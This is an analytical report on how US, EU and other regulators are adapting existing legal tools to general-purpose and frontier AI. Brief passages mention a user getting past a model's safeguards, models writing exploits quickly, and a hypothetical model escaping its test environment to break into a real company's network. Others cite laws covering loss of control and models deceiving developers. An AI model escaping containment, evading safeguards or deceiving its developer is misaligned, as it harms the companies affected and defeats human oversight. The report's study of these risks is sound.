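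The question relied on Section 253 of the Act, which bars state laws that prohibit a company from providing telecommunications service or have that effect. The FCC can override such laws. Phone companies use AI in their work, so the FCC asked whether a state law that limits uses of AI could "effectively" prohibit the service.

INCOMPAS (2025), a trade association for communications companies, urged the FCC to use Section 253 and gave examples of AI uses, including fraud detection, call routing and customer service. The US Chamber of Commerce gave the example of AI that manages and repairs networks.

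The attorneys general of 22 states and the District of Columbia objected in December 2025. They came from both parties. Their filing, the California Attorney General's *Reply Comments of the States* (2025), makes several separate arguments:

- Telecommunications means carrying a user's information from one point to another unchanged. AI generates and transforms information, which makes it an "information service", and the FCC has no general authority over those.
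- A federal appeals court held in 2019 that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, it also lacks authority to override state law.
- Section 253 requires a real obstacle to providing service. The FCC had identified no state AI law that created one.
- The FCC had not defined AI, so states could not tell which laws were at risk.

They also showed that if the FCC could override any state rule on the use of AI, it could stop a state court from disciplining a lawyer who filed a brief full of invented citations.

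The attorneys general seem to have much the stronger argument. Section 253 might apply to a state law that banned automated call routing, because a phone company might be unable to run its network without it. It is hard to see how the section could apply to a law like California's Senate Bill 53, because requiring a frontier developer to publish a safety plan does not prevent anyone from providing phone service.

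In June 2026 the FCC moved from asking questions to proposing rules. *Statement of Chairman Brendan Carr* (Carr, 2026) describes limits on permit delays, fees and extra conditions for network construction, and does not mention state AI laws. Replies to public comments were due by 5 November (FCC, *Comment Due Dates Set for the Build America*, 2026), and the proposed rules are not final.

Even the narrower plan may exceed the FCC's powers. In *Statement of Commissioner Anna Gomez*, Gomez (2026) supported the proposal at this stage but doubted that Section 253 permits blanket rules. She thinks the section's wording suggests that the FCC must consider state requirements one at a time, and that courts may insist on this after *Loper Bright*. If she is right, the FCC could not override state AI laws as a category, which its inquiry had suggested it might do.

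### The disclosure standard

The disclosure standard in Executive Order 14365 is a separate project and matters more for frontier risk. State frontier laws rely heavily on requiring developers to report, and a national standard could replace those requirements with weaker ones. It could also extend reporting to the whole country. The order calls for the standard to override conflicting state laws but does not specify what developers would have to disclose.

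The FCC has 90 days to open this proceeding once Commerce publishes its list of state laws. Commerce missed its 11 March deadline, and Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported on 24 April that the list was still unpublished. Carr had said the FCC would open the proceeding because the order called for it, and that "we're open-minded on where that goes" (FedScoop). In late November, Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) named the main federal attempts to override state laws, and an FCC standard was not among them.

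If the FCC adopts a standard, it will need a statute to base it on. The attorneys general's first two arguments would also apply to the standard, perhaps with more force, because it would regulate AI models directly. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) also argued in the FCC's earlier inquiry that Congress had given the agency no power to override state AI rules.

### The FTC's theory of deception

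Section 5 of the FTC Act bans deceptive business practices. The FTC normally has to show that a company's claim or omission was material and likely to mislead a reasonable consumer. The agency has used this ban against companies that exaggerated what their AI could do, such as DoNotPay, which advertised a "robot lawyer". In comments on the FTC's proposal, Sayyed (2026) describes such cases as consistent with decades of practice on new technologies.

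The July proposal applies the ban on deception to the design of the model. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) sets out the reasoning. AI companies lead people to expect that a model will try to give accurate answers and do what the user asks, so a company that secretly steers the model towards some other aim may deceive its users. Obeying a state law is no excuse, and federal law overrides any state law that requires such deception. Ordinary hallucinations do not count as deception, because no one designs the model to produce them.

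The FTC's main example is Colorado's law. Suppose a company sells banks software that ranks loan applicants by their risk of default. To avoid liability for discrimination under that law, the company adjusts the scores to bring approval rates for different groups closer together, and it does not tell the banks. The FTC could say that the company deceived the banks, which expected its best estimate of risk.

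But the FTC accepts that a clear and prominent disclosure can prevent deception. The company could comply with both laws by adjusting its scores and telling the banks, so there is little of the claimed conflict unless Colorado also requires the company to keep the adjustment secret. Arnold & Porter note that the FTC could also argue that such laws obstruct the purpose of the federal ban by pushing companies towards changes that are hard to disclose fully. This argument is weaker because it depends on how companies might respond to the law rather than on what the law requires.

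EFF (2026), a digital rights group, told the FTC that the policy would violate the First Amendment by letting the government judge which AI answers are accurate enough. EFF also thinks the policy exceeds the agency's authority under Section 5 and is so vague that officials could use it to put improper pressure on AI companies.

The proposal could complicate safety work, though probably not by much. A model can openly refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen without deceiving anyone, but a developer might instead train it to give subtly wrong answers so that a would-be attacker wastes months. That is undisclosed steering away from what the user asked for, and it works only if the user does not know which answers are false. A general notice that the model may withhold or alter dangerous information might satisfy the FTC, but the proposal is quite unclear about how specific a notice must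 be.

The FTC's two commissioners voted for the proposal, and comments closed on 31 July. At the end of November it was still a proposal. BCLP (2026) explains that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, so even a final version would have limited force. A state would lose its law only if a court accepted the FTC's theory. In May, Colorado's governor signed a narrower law to replace the act that the president's order criticised, but the FTC objects to the new law too.

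Congress could make both agencies' theories unnecessary. A bipartisan bill, the FRONTIER Act, would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors now wants stronger state laws to survive, and Democrats take control of the House in January. At a panel on 1 December, EPIC's director questioned whether existing federal agencies have the expertise and coordination to oversee AI (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

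### Who chose the tools

The American case is weaker evidence that regulators reuse their tools than it first appears, because the White House chose much of the outcome in advance. A telecom regulator did find a barrier to telecom service, and a consumer protection agency did find deception. But the order told the FTC which section of its statute to use and required it to explain when that section overrides state law, so even an FTC with no habits would have had to produce something similar.

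The FCC had more freedom. The president's earlier directive referred it to the Communications Act, and the agency appears to have chosen Section 253 itself. It could have kept its next step focused on state AI laws, but the plan Carr described in June was about permits and fees, which are ordinary work for a telecom regulator. This is modest evidence that the agency acted from habit, though a cautious lawyer would have advised the same plan after reading the attorneys general's objections.

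The White House had one goal and looked for agencies whose powers might serve it: lawsuits at Justice, grants at Commerce, disclosure at the FCC and deception law at the FTC. A forecaster who knew the goal and those powers could have predicted much of the order. To forecast a centrally directed campaign like this one, it is probably better to start with what the president wants and then ask which statutes could plausibly achieve it.

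### One European law and three kinds of enforcer

The EU's AI Act sets the same law for every member state and lets each country choose who enforces it, which is the reverse of the American arrangement. Member states had until August 2025 to name their authorities, and many were late.

In its bill to apply the AI Act, the German government chose the Bundesnetzagentur, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways. The agency already checks radio equipment and can take unsafe or non-compliant products off the market. The Act works in a similar way, so the government seems to have chosen the agency for the tools it already has. Germany's data protection authorities had asked for the job in 2024.

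The Dutch data protection authority has coordinated oversight of algorithms in the Netherlands since 2023. In 2024, it and the digital infrastructure authority, which manages radio spectrum, advised the government to divide most of the AI Act work between them. The division depends on Dutch legislation, so the Netherlands is only a provisional example of a data protection authority enforcing the Act.

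Spain set up a new agency, AESIA, which began work in 2024. It has no home sector, though its staff and advisers bring habits from other sectors. Spain's government has also proposed that older bodies oversee some AI systems. For example, the data protection authority would oversee certain biometric systems.

The Act limits how much these choices matter. It specifies which uses are banned or high-risk, what companies must do and what the authorities may demand. It therefore fixes two of the four parts of a forecast, the trigger and the addressee, and much of a third, the instrument. It also settles part of the institutional form, because it normally assigns high-risk AI in banks to the financial supervisors that oversee them, and AI in products such as medical devices to existing product regulators. The European Commission, not these national authorities, enforces the Act's duties on developers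 of general-purpose models.

Authorities that apply the same law can still decide which cases to take first and how strictly to enforce it. In data protection, for example, Italy's authority restricted ChatGPT within days of a breach, while its counterparts elsewhere in the EU did not, although they all belonged to the same sector and applied the same regulation.

The AI Act is too new to show whether its enforcers differ in this way. Its bans have applied since February 2025, and the penalties for breaking them since August 2025. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, in most cases to as late as December 2027. Even without a delay, authorities would have had only four months to enforce those duties. So far the three countries have mostly produced advice. The Bundesnetzagentur opened a help desk for companies, the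 Dutch authority publishes regular reports on AI risks, and Spain issued sixteen compliance guides based on its sandbox.

If home sector matters, the Bundesnetzagentur should favour product checks and technical documents, as it does with radio equipment, and the Dutch data protection authority should favour complaints about people's rights. Legacy tools give no basis for predicting what AESIA will favour. The forecast would be wrong if the German and Dutch authorities took up similar cases in similar ways.

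It will take a fair number of cases to tell whether the Dutch and German authorities have different priorities. Suppose 8 of the first 10 Dutch investigations concern individual rights, compared with 5 of the first 10 German ones. If the two authorities had the same priorities, a gap at least that large would still appear about 35 percent of the time. With 100 investigations each and the same percentages, a gap that large would almost never appear by chance.

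## A count of AI rules in twenty jurisdictions

Most of the comparisons so far draw on a handful of documents each. Schwab and colleagues' August 2026 paper uses a much larger sample, 382 provisions in twenty jurisdictions, and records who issued each rule, who has to follow it and what legal force it has. The paper is good evidence that governments rely on older bodies to deal with general-purpose AI, but it provides much less evidence about whether those bodies reuse their old tools.

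### Which countries they chose

The sample consists of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Kenya, Peru, Germany and Japan. Schwab and colleagues call them "AI middle powers", places that host no frontier developer but have some influence over how people use AI. They left out the United States and China because developers there build most of the leading models. France and Canada are borderline cases. Mistral AI and Cohere train general-purpose models there, but the estimated computation used to train those models falls below California's threshold for a frontier model.

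The team looked for countries in a spread of regions, with languages its members could read. It then scored each country on factors such as economic weight and computing infrastructure to check that the sample covered a wide range. The countries are not a random sample, and the paper warns against generalising from them.

Leaving out the two largest AI powers affects the results. A government with no frontier developer has an obvious reason to regulate the banks and websites that use AI, whatever tools its regulators have. The count may also miss a major case of old law adapted to AI. Cullen International's *Global trends in AI regulation* (2026), which covers fourteen jurisdictions including both countries, found that five impose AI duties by amending existing laws or adopting secondary rules, with China the most extensive example.

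### What counted as a provision

Five researchers searched official texts between 8 June and 30 July 2026. To qualify, a document had to define general-purpose AI or a type of it, such as generative AI, or contain rules responding to risks specific to such AI. Documents other than national strategies also had to direct someone to do something. The researchers found 101 qualifying documents.

They then extracted the rules in four areas: assessing large-scale risks, testing models or checking claims about them, banning certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. They normally counted each section of a document as one provision, however many duties it contained. A regulator that split one long section into ten short ones could therefore raise its count from one to ten without adding any duties.

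The count leaves out many documents that a forecaster would want. It includes bills before a parliament but not regulators' consultation drafts. Of the six financial documents scored earlier, it includes only those from India, South Korea and the UAE. Singapore's was still a proposal, and the British and Canadian ones are probably missing because they cover AI models in general. The health provisions also leave out South Korea's guidance on generative AI medical devices, although the country is in the sample.

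### How they measured legal force

Schwab and colleagues coded the legal form of each document separately from the wording of each provision, and the wording varies much more than the legal form. By legal form, 85 of the 382 provisions are binding law in force, and 44 of those come from the EU and Brazil.

| What the provision does | Number |
|---|---|
| Recommends, from a body without enforcement powers | 126 |
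| Recommends, from a body with enforcement powers | 55 |
| Requires | 94 |
| Gives an institution a standing task | 27 |
| Prohibits | 64 |
| Requires a report | 9 |
| Permits | 7 |

Most of the 94 requirements are not legally binding, but such rules can have more force than their legal form suggests. Japan's guideline on government purchases of generative AI, for example, uses mandatory language but creates no legally enforceable duty. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies nevertheless take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey".

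The coding can also make a rule look stronger than it is. The 55 recommendations in the second row count as "enforceable soft law" because the regulators that issued them have enforcement powers, even if a regulator could never punish a firm for ignoring that particular advice. The OCC's guidance on model risk might qualify, although the OCC has promised not to criticise banks merely for departing from it. Only 32 recommendations have an enforcement route according to a separate part of the coding, which records what backs each one.

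Other researchers can reach different results for the same country. Cullen International lists Singapore among the jurisdictions with no binding rules specific to AI, while Schwab and colleagues count three binding Singaporean documents. They probably differ on how closely a law must concern AI to be counted.

### Older bodies with new work

The documents name 144 public bodies with a role in governing AI. Of these, 84 existed before governments took up AI and have since gained a formal AI mandate. Another 29 also existed before then and deal with AI without a formal mandate. Governments created, or proposed to create, the other 31 specifically for AI.

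Only four of those 31 have enforcement powers: the European AI Office, two bodies in the UAE, and Kenya's AI commissioner, whose office exists only in a bill. Roughly 58 percent of the older bodies have such powers, compared with 13 percent of the new ones and about 48 percent of all 144. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds. If the British or Canadian institute found that a model could help someone make a pathogen, it could not order the developer to change the model.

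The difference in enforcement powers between old and new bodies is large, but it overstates what the older ones can do about AI. The researchers recorded whether a body had enforcement powers of any kind, not whether it could use them on AI. A central bank that can revoke a bank's licence counts as having enforcement powers, even if it has no authority over the company that trained the bank's chatbot.

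Most public bodies are older than generative AI, which also helps explain the high share of older bodies in the count. Many of the older bodies are not regulators. Ministries and departments are the largest group, with 53, compared with 33 sector regulators and 15 data protection authorities. Ministries usually write policy and draft laws, so their involvement is weak evidence that examiners or device reviewers are carrying over their methods.

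### What the sector rules cover

Twenty-five of the 101 documents deal with a particular sector, and they contain 97 of the 382 provisions. These documents come from ten jurisdictions. The categories only partly match the five kinds of regulator compared so far.

| Kind of regulator | Provisions in its sector | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | 21 | India, Israel, South Korea, UAE, UK |
| Medical device | 8, under health | Singapore |
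| Competition | 4 | UK |
| Data protection | No sector category | |
| Telecom | No sector category | |

The other 64 provisions concern online services, criminal law, elections, courts, children's safety and cybersecurity. Data protection rules can still appear among the general rules on AI. India's nine documents cover online intermediaries, cyber emergencies, banking and national AI policy, so TRAI's plan for an AI authority appears to be missing.

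Financial services supplied the most provisions, and 15 of its 21 are enforceable soft law. Much of this result follows from the coding, since financial supervisors usually have enforcement powers. The one financial document with no enforceable provisions is India's, which came from an advisory committee. But the "enforceable" label seems right for the UAE, where an expert reviewer said a firm ignoring the central bank's note would risk its licence.

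Sector rules rarely apply to the companies that build models. Of the 97 provisions, 25 apply to providers, the companies that supply AI models or systems. These 25 include the four unenforceable provisions from Singapore and Britain on evaluating the model itself. Schwab and colleagues found that every enforceable sector provision applies instead to AI already running inside a supervised organisation.

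General AI rules do only slightly better. Across all sectors, the researchers found 136 provisions on evaluation. Six are binding, and only two of those apply to the company that built the model, one in the EU and one in South Korea. Of the 127 prohibitions, one concerns chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none concerns AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Defence and national security law, which the study excludes, may contain more such rules.

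### Why old triggers matter

A reporting duty borrowed from older rules usually still covers only the events those rules were written for, so other dangerous events can go unreported. For example, if a hospital's chatbot gave a stranger working instructions for making a toxin, rules on data breaches, service outages and money laundering would probably not require a report.

Of the 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents, eight use channels built to report other things, such as financial crime or cyber incidents. A regulator can change what triggers a report, as Israel's anti-money-laundering authority did. India's cyber emergency team also added AI-assisted exploitation to the events that organisations should report within six hours. Only three of the 27, two from the EU and one for Brazil's courts, state both a deadline and a penalty or other consequence for missing it.

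### The exception in Dubai

Schwab and colleagues found only two binding AI provisions in the UAE, both in the data protection regulations of the Dubai International Financial Centre (DIFC). The DIFC has its own data protection law, but it is a financial free zone, so a forecaster might expect its binding AI rules to come from a financial regulator.

AGORA, an archive of AI laws, has an unofficial copy of the *DIFC Data Protection Regulations, Regulation 10* (2023). The first provision bans the commercial use of an autonomous system to process personal data unless people define or approve the system's purposes, or set the principles and limits within which it can define its own. The system must also meet design principles, such as fairness and security, and any certification requirements.

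The second bans commercial use for certain high-risk processing unless four conditions are met:

- The data protection commissioner has set audit and certification requirements for such systems.
- The system complies with them.
- People have defined or approved all its purposes.
- The company using or running it has appointed an "Autonomous Systems Officer", whose role closely follows that of a data protection officer.

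According to Mayer Brown's *AI Regulation in the DIFC* (2026), the commissioner had still not set those requirements by January 2026. Read literally, the regulation had therefore banned this processing for more than two years. The commissioner later issued a certification framework, using existing powers to accredit the organisations that certify companies.

Dubai is a financial centre that did not regulate AI through financial law, but it is still a case of carry-over. The earlier forecast for data protection authorities would have been right about the trigger and the institutional form. It would have been partly right about the instrument, because it left out certification, and about the addressee, because the bans can also apply to a developer that offers its system commercially.

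The requirement for human limits covers only the purposes for which a system processes personal data, so it is not a general rule against loss of control. The hospital chatbot could comply with it and still give instructions for making a toxin. In 2026 the DIFC proposed adding safety, including the risk of physical harm, to its design principles. According to Hadef & Partners' *AI and Data Privacy*, the proposal would also let the commissioner recognise outside certification schemes. The consultation closed on 18 July.

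### What the count can prove

The count cannot show whether a regulator's home sector predicts what it proposes. If a bank supervisor published guidance telling banks to validate their AI models, the forecast would be right, and if the guidance instead told banks to get the supervisor's approval for each model, the forecast would be clearly wrong. In either case, the count would add one document from an older body to the total for financial services, with duties on the same banks.

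Sector and country are also hard to separate. All the health provisions come from Singapore, all the competition provisions from Britain, all the court provisions from Brazil and all the sector-specific cybersecurity provisions from France. If Singapore's health rules differ from Britain's competition rules, the reason could be the sector or the country.

The paper contains some examples of old methods in new rules. The UAE central bank's note calls for outside experts to review the cybersecurity of AI suppliers every year, which Schwab and colleagues describe as ordinary vendor risk management applied to AI. This is evidence of carry-over, but the paper does not count how often it happens.

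Schwab and colleagues suggest, as a hypothesis for further research, that the overall pattern arises because governments rely on older institutions, which regulate the firms they already have relationships with, mostly users of AI. The absence of frontier developers from all twenty jurisdictions could also explain much of the pattern. The EU and South Korea are some evidence against this alternative, since both impose binding duties on developers although neither hosts a frontier developer.

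The paper is a working draft, and its figures may change as the team revises the data. The text says that Taiwan has no evaluation rules, but a table lists some. The text also treats a Brazilian judicial resolution as binding law, while the references label it soft law. If Brazil's ten court provisions were all soft law, the binding share would fall from 22 to about 20 percent.

The 587 records include 205 findings that a jurisdiction had no rule in a given area. AI models helped to code 471 of the 587. MIT's *AI Governance Map*, a separate project, used language models to classify about 1,000 mostly American documents and found that the models tended to overstate what a document covered when it contained governance language. Schwab and colleagues had a researcher check every model-assisted record against the original text, which should catch many such errors. But each jurisdiction had only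 one main researcher, so some differences between countries could come from how individual researchers coded the records.

The main findings held when the researchers repeated the analysis without twelve documents that qualified only because they defined a type of AI, such as generative AI.

The team's existing data may allow a direct test of the forecasts. The team has published its lists of documents and bodies, but other researchers have to request the records of individual provisions, which include the type of evaluation, who performs it and what triggers a reporting duty. A researcher could group the provisions by the regulator that issued them and compare them with predictions written in advance.

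## How regulators responded to frontier models in 2026

In April 2026 Canada's bank supervisor warned banks about Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic that was unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. British and EU financial authorities issued similar warnings over the next three months. They told banks to improve their defences, but none placed a duty on the companies that build such models.

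### Why bank supervisors were worried

Security researchers used to find serious software flaws only rarely. When they found one, they often gave the software's maker 90 days to fix it before telling the public. An attacker then needed days or weeks to write a working attack. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026), issued by the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole, says that frontier models can now write one in minutes or hours.

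Fixing a flaw can also help attackers, because the patch shows them which part of the code was weak. The ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) explains that AI models can work backwards from a patch to the flaw. If finding the flaw this way takes an attacker one day and a bank spends five days testing the patch before installing it, the bank is exposed for four days.

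A bank could skip testing patches, but a faulty patch can also stop its services. Banks may soon have many more patches to install. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in a single month, about 20 times its normal rate. Suppose one rushed patch in 100 causes an outage. A bank that installs 20 patches a month would have an outage about every five months, but at 400 patches a month it would have about four outages every month.

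The evidence on actual attacks is less clear. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took less than 11 minutes to finish a task that takes a human expert about 12 hours. But nobody was defending the systems in the institute's tests, so the results don't show that a model can reliably break into a well-protected bank. The Bank of England still told firms not to count on the models' current limits. It also cited evidence that models with downloadable weights may be only four to eight months behind the best closed ones, so restricting access to the closed models would mostly just delay attackers' access to similar capabilities.

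### What banks and developers had to do

| Document | What banks should do | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian bulletin, April | Consider faster patching, stronger logins and AI-based defences | Nothing |
| UK joint statement, May | Brief their boards, fix more flaws faster, check suppliers and prepare to recover from attacks | Nothing |
| ESRB warning, June | Review and update their cybersecurity | Take part in a coordinated response, but with no specific duty |
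| European Central Bank letter, July | Submit an action plan by 31 October | Nothing |
| Bank of England report, July | Follow the joint statement and plan for a lasting rise in patching | Nothing, though it recognises that their actions matter |

Canada's banking regulator, OSFI, emailed its warning on 29 April to technology, security and risk chiefs at banks and insurers. The public learned of the email in July, after Reuters obtained it under access-to-information rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *Canada's banking regulator named Claude Mythos in a warning to banks*). OSFI's bulletin, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2026), refers banks to three existing guidelines, on technology risk, operational resilience and outside suppliers. Although OSFI had named Mythos, it told Reuters that "our focus is not the technology itself" but how firms manage the risks of using it, GDN Online reported.

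In Britain, the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury said their joint statement was not meant to introduce new expectations. The statement covers patching, insurance and the replacement of old systems.

The European Central Bank (ECB) put the most pressure on banks. In the letter *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), the head of the ECB's supervisory board told the chief executives of the largest euro-area banks to submit plans with deadlines, resources and named responsibilities. Supervisors would then discuss each plan with the bank and monitor its progress. The letter relies on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), a binding EU law on financial firms' technology risks. The ECB postponed an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February to give banks time for the work.

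The forecast was that these supervisors would tell banks to validate AI models and keep records of them. The supervisors did reuse their existing tools, but not quite the ones forecast. Like most ordinary bank guidance on AI, the forecast advice applies when a bank uses a model. The 2026 warnings also apply to banks that use no AI, because the danger comes from attackers who use it. The forecast was right about who would be addressed and about the institutional form, wrong about what would prompt the guidance, and at best partly right about the instrument. A forecaster who had listed the supervisors' powers over cybersecurity as well as model risk would have done better.

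### Why the supervisors did not regulate developers

The supervisors acknowledged that banks could not solve the problem alone. The Bank of England wrote that how quickly flaws were found and fixed would also depend on frontier developers, software vendors and the volunteers who maintain open-source code. The ESRB concluded that there was not yet a fully effective way to reduce the risk, and that any such solution would have to involve AI companies.

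But bank supervisors have little authority over those companies. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Bailey (2026), the Bank of England's governor, said that the Bank was talking directly to leading AI providers. Unlike bank supervision, these talks are voluntary. Bailey also expected the Treasury to name the first critical suppliers to the financial sector within days, though that would give regulators power only over the suppliers named.

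The ESRB pointed to the EU's AI Act as a possible way to reach developers, since it covers general-purpose models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based. The European Commission enforces that part of the Act, so the ESRB, a financial body, was suggesting that another body act. This seems sensible and is some evidence that supervisors recognise the limits of their own tools.

The authorities put different weight on access to the models. Bailey called some restriction on access an important part of managing the risk. The ESRB wanted the EU and its member states to have adequate access to new models, because banks without access would be worse at finding their own flaws. It warned that giving access only to some countries or types of firm would split the EU's financial market. Both have a point, but wider access for defenders also means more accounts for attackers to steal, and the ESRB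 based its case only on the needs of finance.

### The other four kinds of regulator

Telecom, competition, data protection and medical-device regulators also addressed AI in 2026, but their best-documented work, such as India's spam rules and the FDA's discussion paper, does not cover how a company should prepare for a model like Mythos.

These regulators may have contacted firms privately, as the Canadian supervisor did for more than two months before its email became public, so this does not prove that they ignored such models. Telecom regulators had the most obvious reason to act, because some of them already enforce network security and the Bank of England named telecoms as a sector from which disruption could spread to finance. A competition authority would have had much weaker grounds to act, since a model's ability to find software flaws is not in itself a sign of market power.

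### How export controls took two models offline

The strongest action against a frontier developer came from a sixth kind of regulator, the US Commerce Department, which controls exports that could threaten national security, such as advanced chips. A company needs a licence to send controlled items to certain countries or buyers. Sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the United States can also count as an export, which lawyers call a "deemed export".

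On 12 June 2026 the department sent Anthropic a letter about two newer models, Claude Mythos 5 and the publicly available Claude Fable 5. The company now needed a licence before it let any foreign national use them, including its own employees in the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter arrived at 5:21 that afternoon and gave no details of the security concern. The company understood that someone had bypassed Fable's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic argued that other public models could find the same minor flaws, and that recalling models for such narrow weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases. It still thought the government should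 be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law.

The department used an old tool, the "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. Officials send these letters regularly, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that they usually concern chips or chipmaking equipment for specific buyers in China. This letter covered every foreigner in the world, which was unprecedented.

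Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two more new features:

- The department appeared to treat an AI model itself as controlled technology. Earlier rules had covered a model's weights, the numbers that someone would need to run a copy.
- It treated using a model over the internet as an export. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 it had advised companies that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or code changed hands.

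Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that at least some legislators thought it did not already have it. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that it went beyond the statute.

The department relaxed its position within two weeks. On 26 June it let approved organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5. In its letter, the department said the company had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The department withdrew all the June controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added safeguards, and Anthropic planned to restore access the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced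 Mythos and Fable models*.

This was carry-over, and it worked far faster than anything the other regulators had tried. Britain's competition authority took 15 months to decide that merger rules did not cover Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI. A forecaster in 2021 could have named the instrument, because the Commerce Department already had the power to require export licences. The timing would have been much harder to predict, because the same administration had announced in 2025 that it would scrap its predecessor's export rule for AI. Just Security also mentions speculation that the government singled Anthropic out, since the Department of War had labelled the company a supply chain risk in February. If so, politics explains the choice of company better than the department's habits do.

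Export controls are an awkward tool for managing the risks of frontier models because they depend on who receives a technology. If Anthropic had been able to check every user's nationality, Americans could have kept using Fable with the same weakness in its safeguards, and an American criminal could have exploited that weakness. The letter kept the models from American attackers only because Anthropic couldn't block foreign users alone.

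The letter was meant to keep a hacking tool from foreign attackers, but it also affected the bank supervisors' plans. European institutions, including banks, that had been using Anthropic's models to look for flaws lost access to the latest ones. The ESRB's July report still described that access as suspended and warned that the United States might extend such controls.

### Voluntary testing before release

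Ten days before the Commerce letter, President Trump signed an executive order on the security of frontier models. Less than two weeks before signing it, he had postponed a ceremony for a similar order, according to *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026). The new order invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to a month before release.

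National security agencies designed the scheme. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directed them to build a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities. A developer can then ask whether an unreleased model is capable enough to qualify for the scheme. The order also directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials work together to find and fix software flaws (CGTN, 2026).

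Checking a product before release resembles the FDA's method for medical devices, but the order states that nothing in it authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* interprets this as ruling out an "FDA for AI", but argues that the benchmark is exactly what a mandatory system would need.

Critics think the scheme became mandatory in practice almost at once. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June to only a small group of partners. The same day, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, called the scheme an involuntary approval system and cited both GPT-5.6 and Fable. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, reaches a similar conclusion.

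The two cases are not equally good evidence. OpenAI agreed to a request and described the limit as a short-term step while it worked with officials on a repeatable process. The Fable letter was compulsory, but it relied on export law rather than the June order. Still, a company that has watched the government switch off a rival's model will probably not refuse a request, so the critics seem right about the pressure, though not about its legal source.

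The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September a coalition organised by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the president to release it. Secrecy is normal for the agencies that designed the framework, and the Commerce Department's is-informed letters are also private. But without a published text, outsiders can't tell whether the tests cover only cyberattacks or also loss of control and assistance with biological weapons.

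### Internal controls and outside auditors

In September several frontier developers also made voluntary commitments to the US government on internal controls and outside auditors. Banks have long had both, but so have most large companies in any industry, so the resemblance to bank supervision is weak evidence that anyone copied a financial regulator. Bank examination also gets much of its force from a supervisor with legal authority who can read the auditor's findings and act on them, and the commitments include no such supervisor.

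### A break-in that causes no damage

Suppose a developer tests how well a new model can break into a practice network, and a setup mistake lets the model reach the internet and get into a real company's system. Nobody loses personal data, no service goes down, and no customer is harmed. Broadly similar incidents happened in 2026.

Few existing rules would require anyone to report this. The table lists a well-known reporting rule for each kind of regulator, on the assumption that the regulator oversees the company.

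| Regulator | Event that someone must report | Would this break-in count? |
|---|---|---|
| Telecom (US) | A large outage, such as 30,000 phone users cut off for 30 minutes | No |
| Financial (US) | An incident that materially disrupts a bank's operations or is reasonably likely to | No |
| Competition (US) | A large planned merger | No |
| Data protection (EU) | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | Only if the model got into personal data |
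| Medical device (US) | A death or serious injury that a device may have contributed to, or a malfunction that could cause one | No |

Under the GDPR, unauthorised access to personal data is a breach even if nobody copies or deletes anything. The company might have to tell the data protection authority within 72 hours if the model opened a file of customers' addresses, but would have nothing to report under the GDPR if it opened only machine settings.

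An EU bank might have to report the break-in under DORA. Malicious, unauthorised access to a bank's systems can count as a major incident if it could lead to a loss of data, even if it causes no outage. It is unclear whether access by a model that got out of its test environment counts as "malicious". A bank that found an unknown intruder would probably assume it was a criminal and report it before learning that it was a model.

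The clearest reporting duty comes from a cybersecurity agency, India's cyber emergency team, which requires organisations to report unauthorised access to their IT systems within six hours, even if it does no harm. This trigger fits the case much better than the five in the table, which come from rules about other kinds of incidents.

In the Indian, GDPR and DORA examples, the duty to report falls on the company whose systems the model entered, and that company may never notice the break-in. The developer has the test logs and is much more likely to know what happened, but none of those rules requires it to tell a regulator about a break-in at another company.

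Laws aimed at frontier developers rightly make them responsible for reporting incidents, but mostly only when the harm is serious. California's Senate Bill 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident. Such incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A quiet break-in with no deception probably would not count.

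The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers also sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, so a cautious developer might report the break-in.

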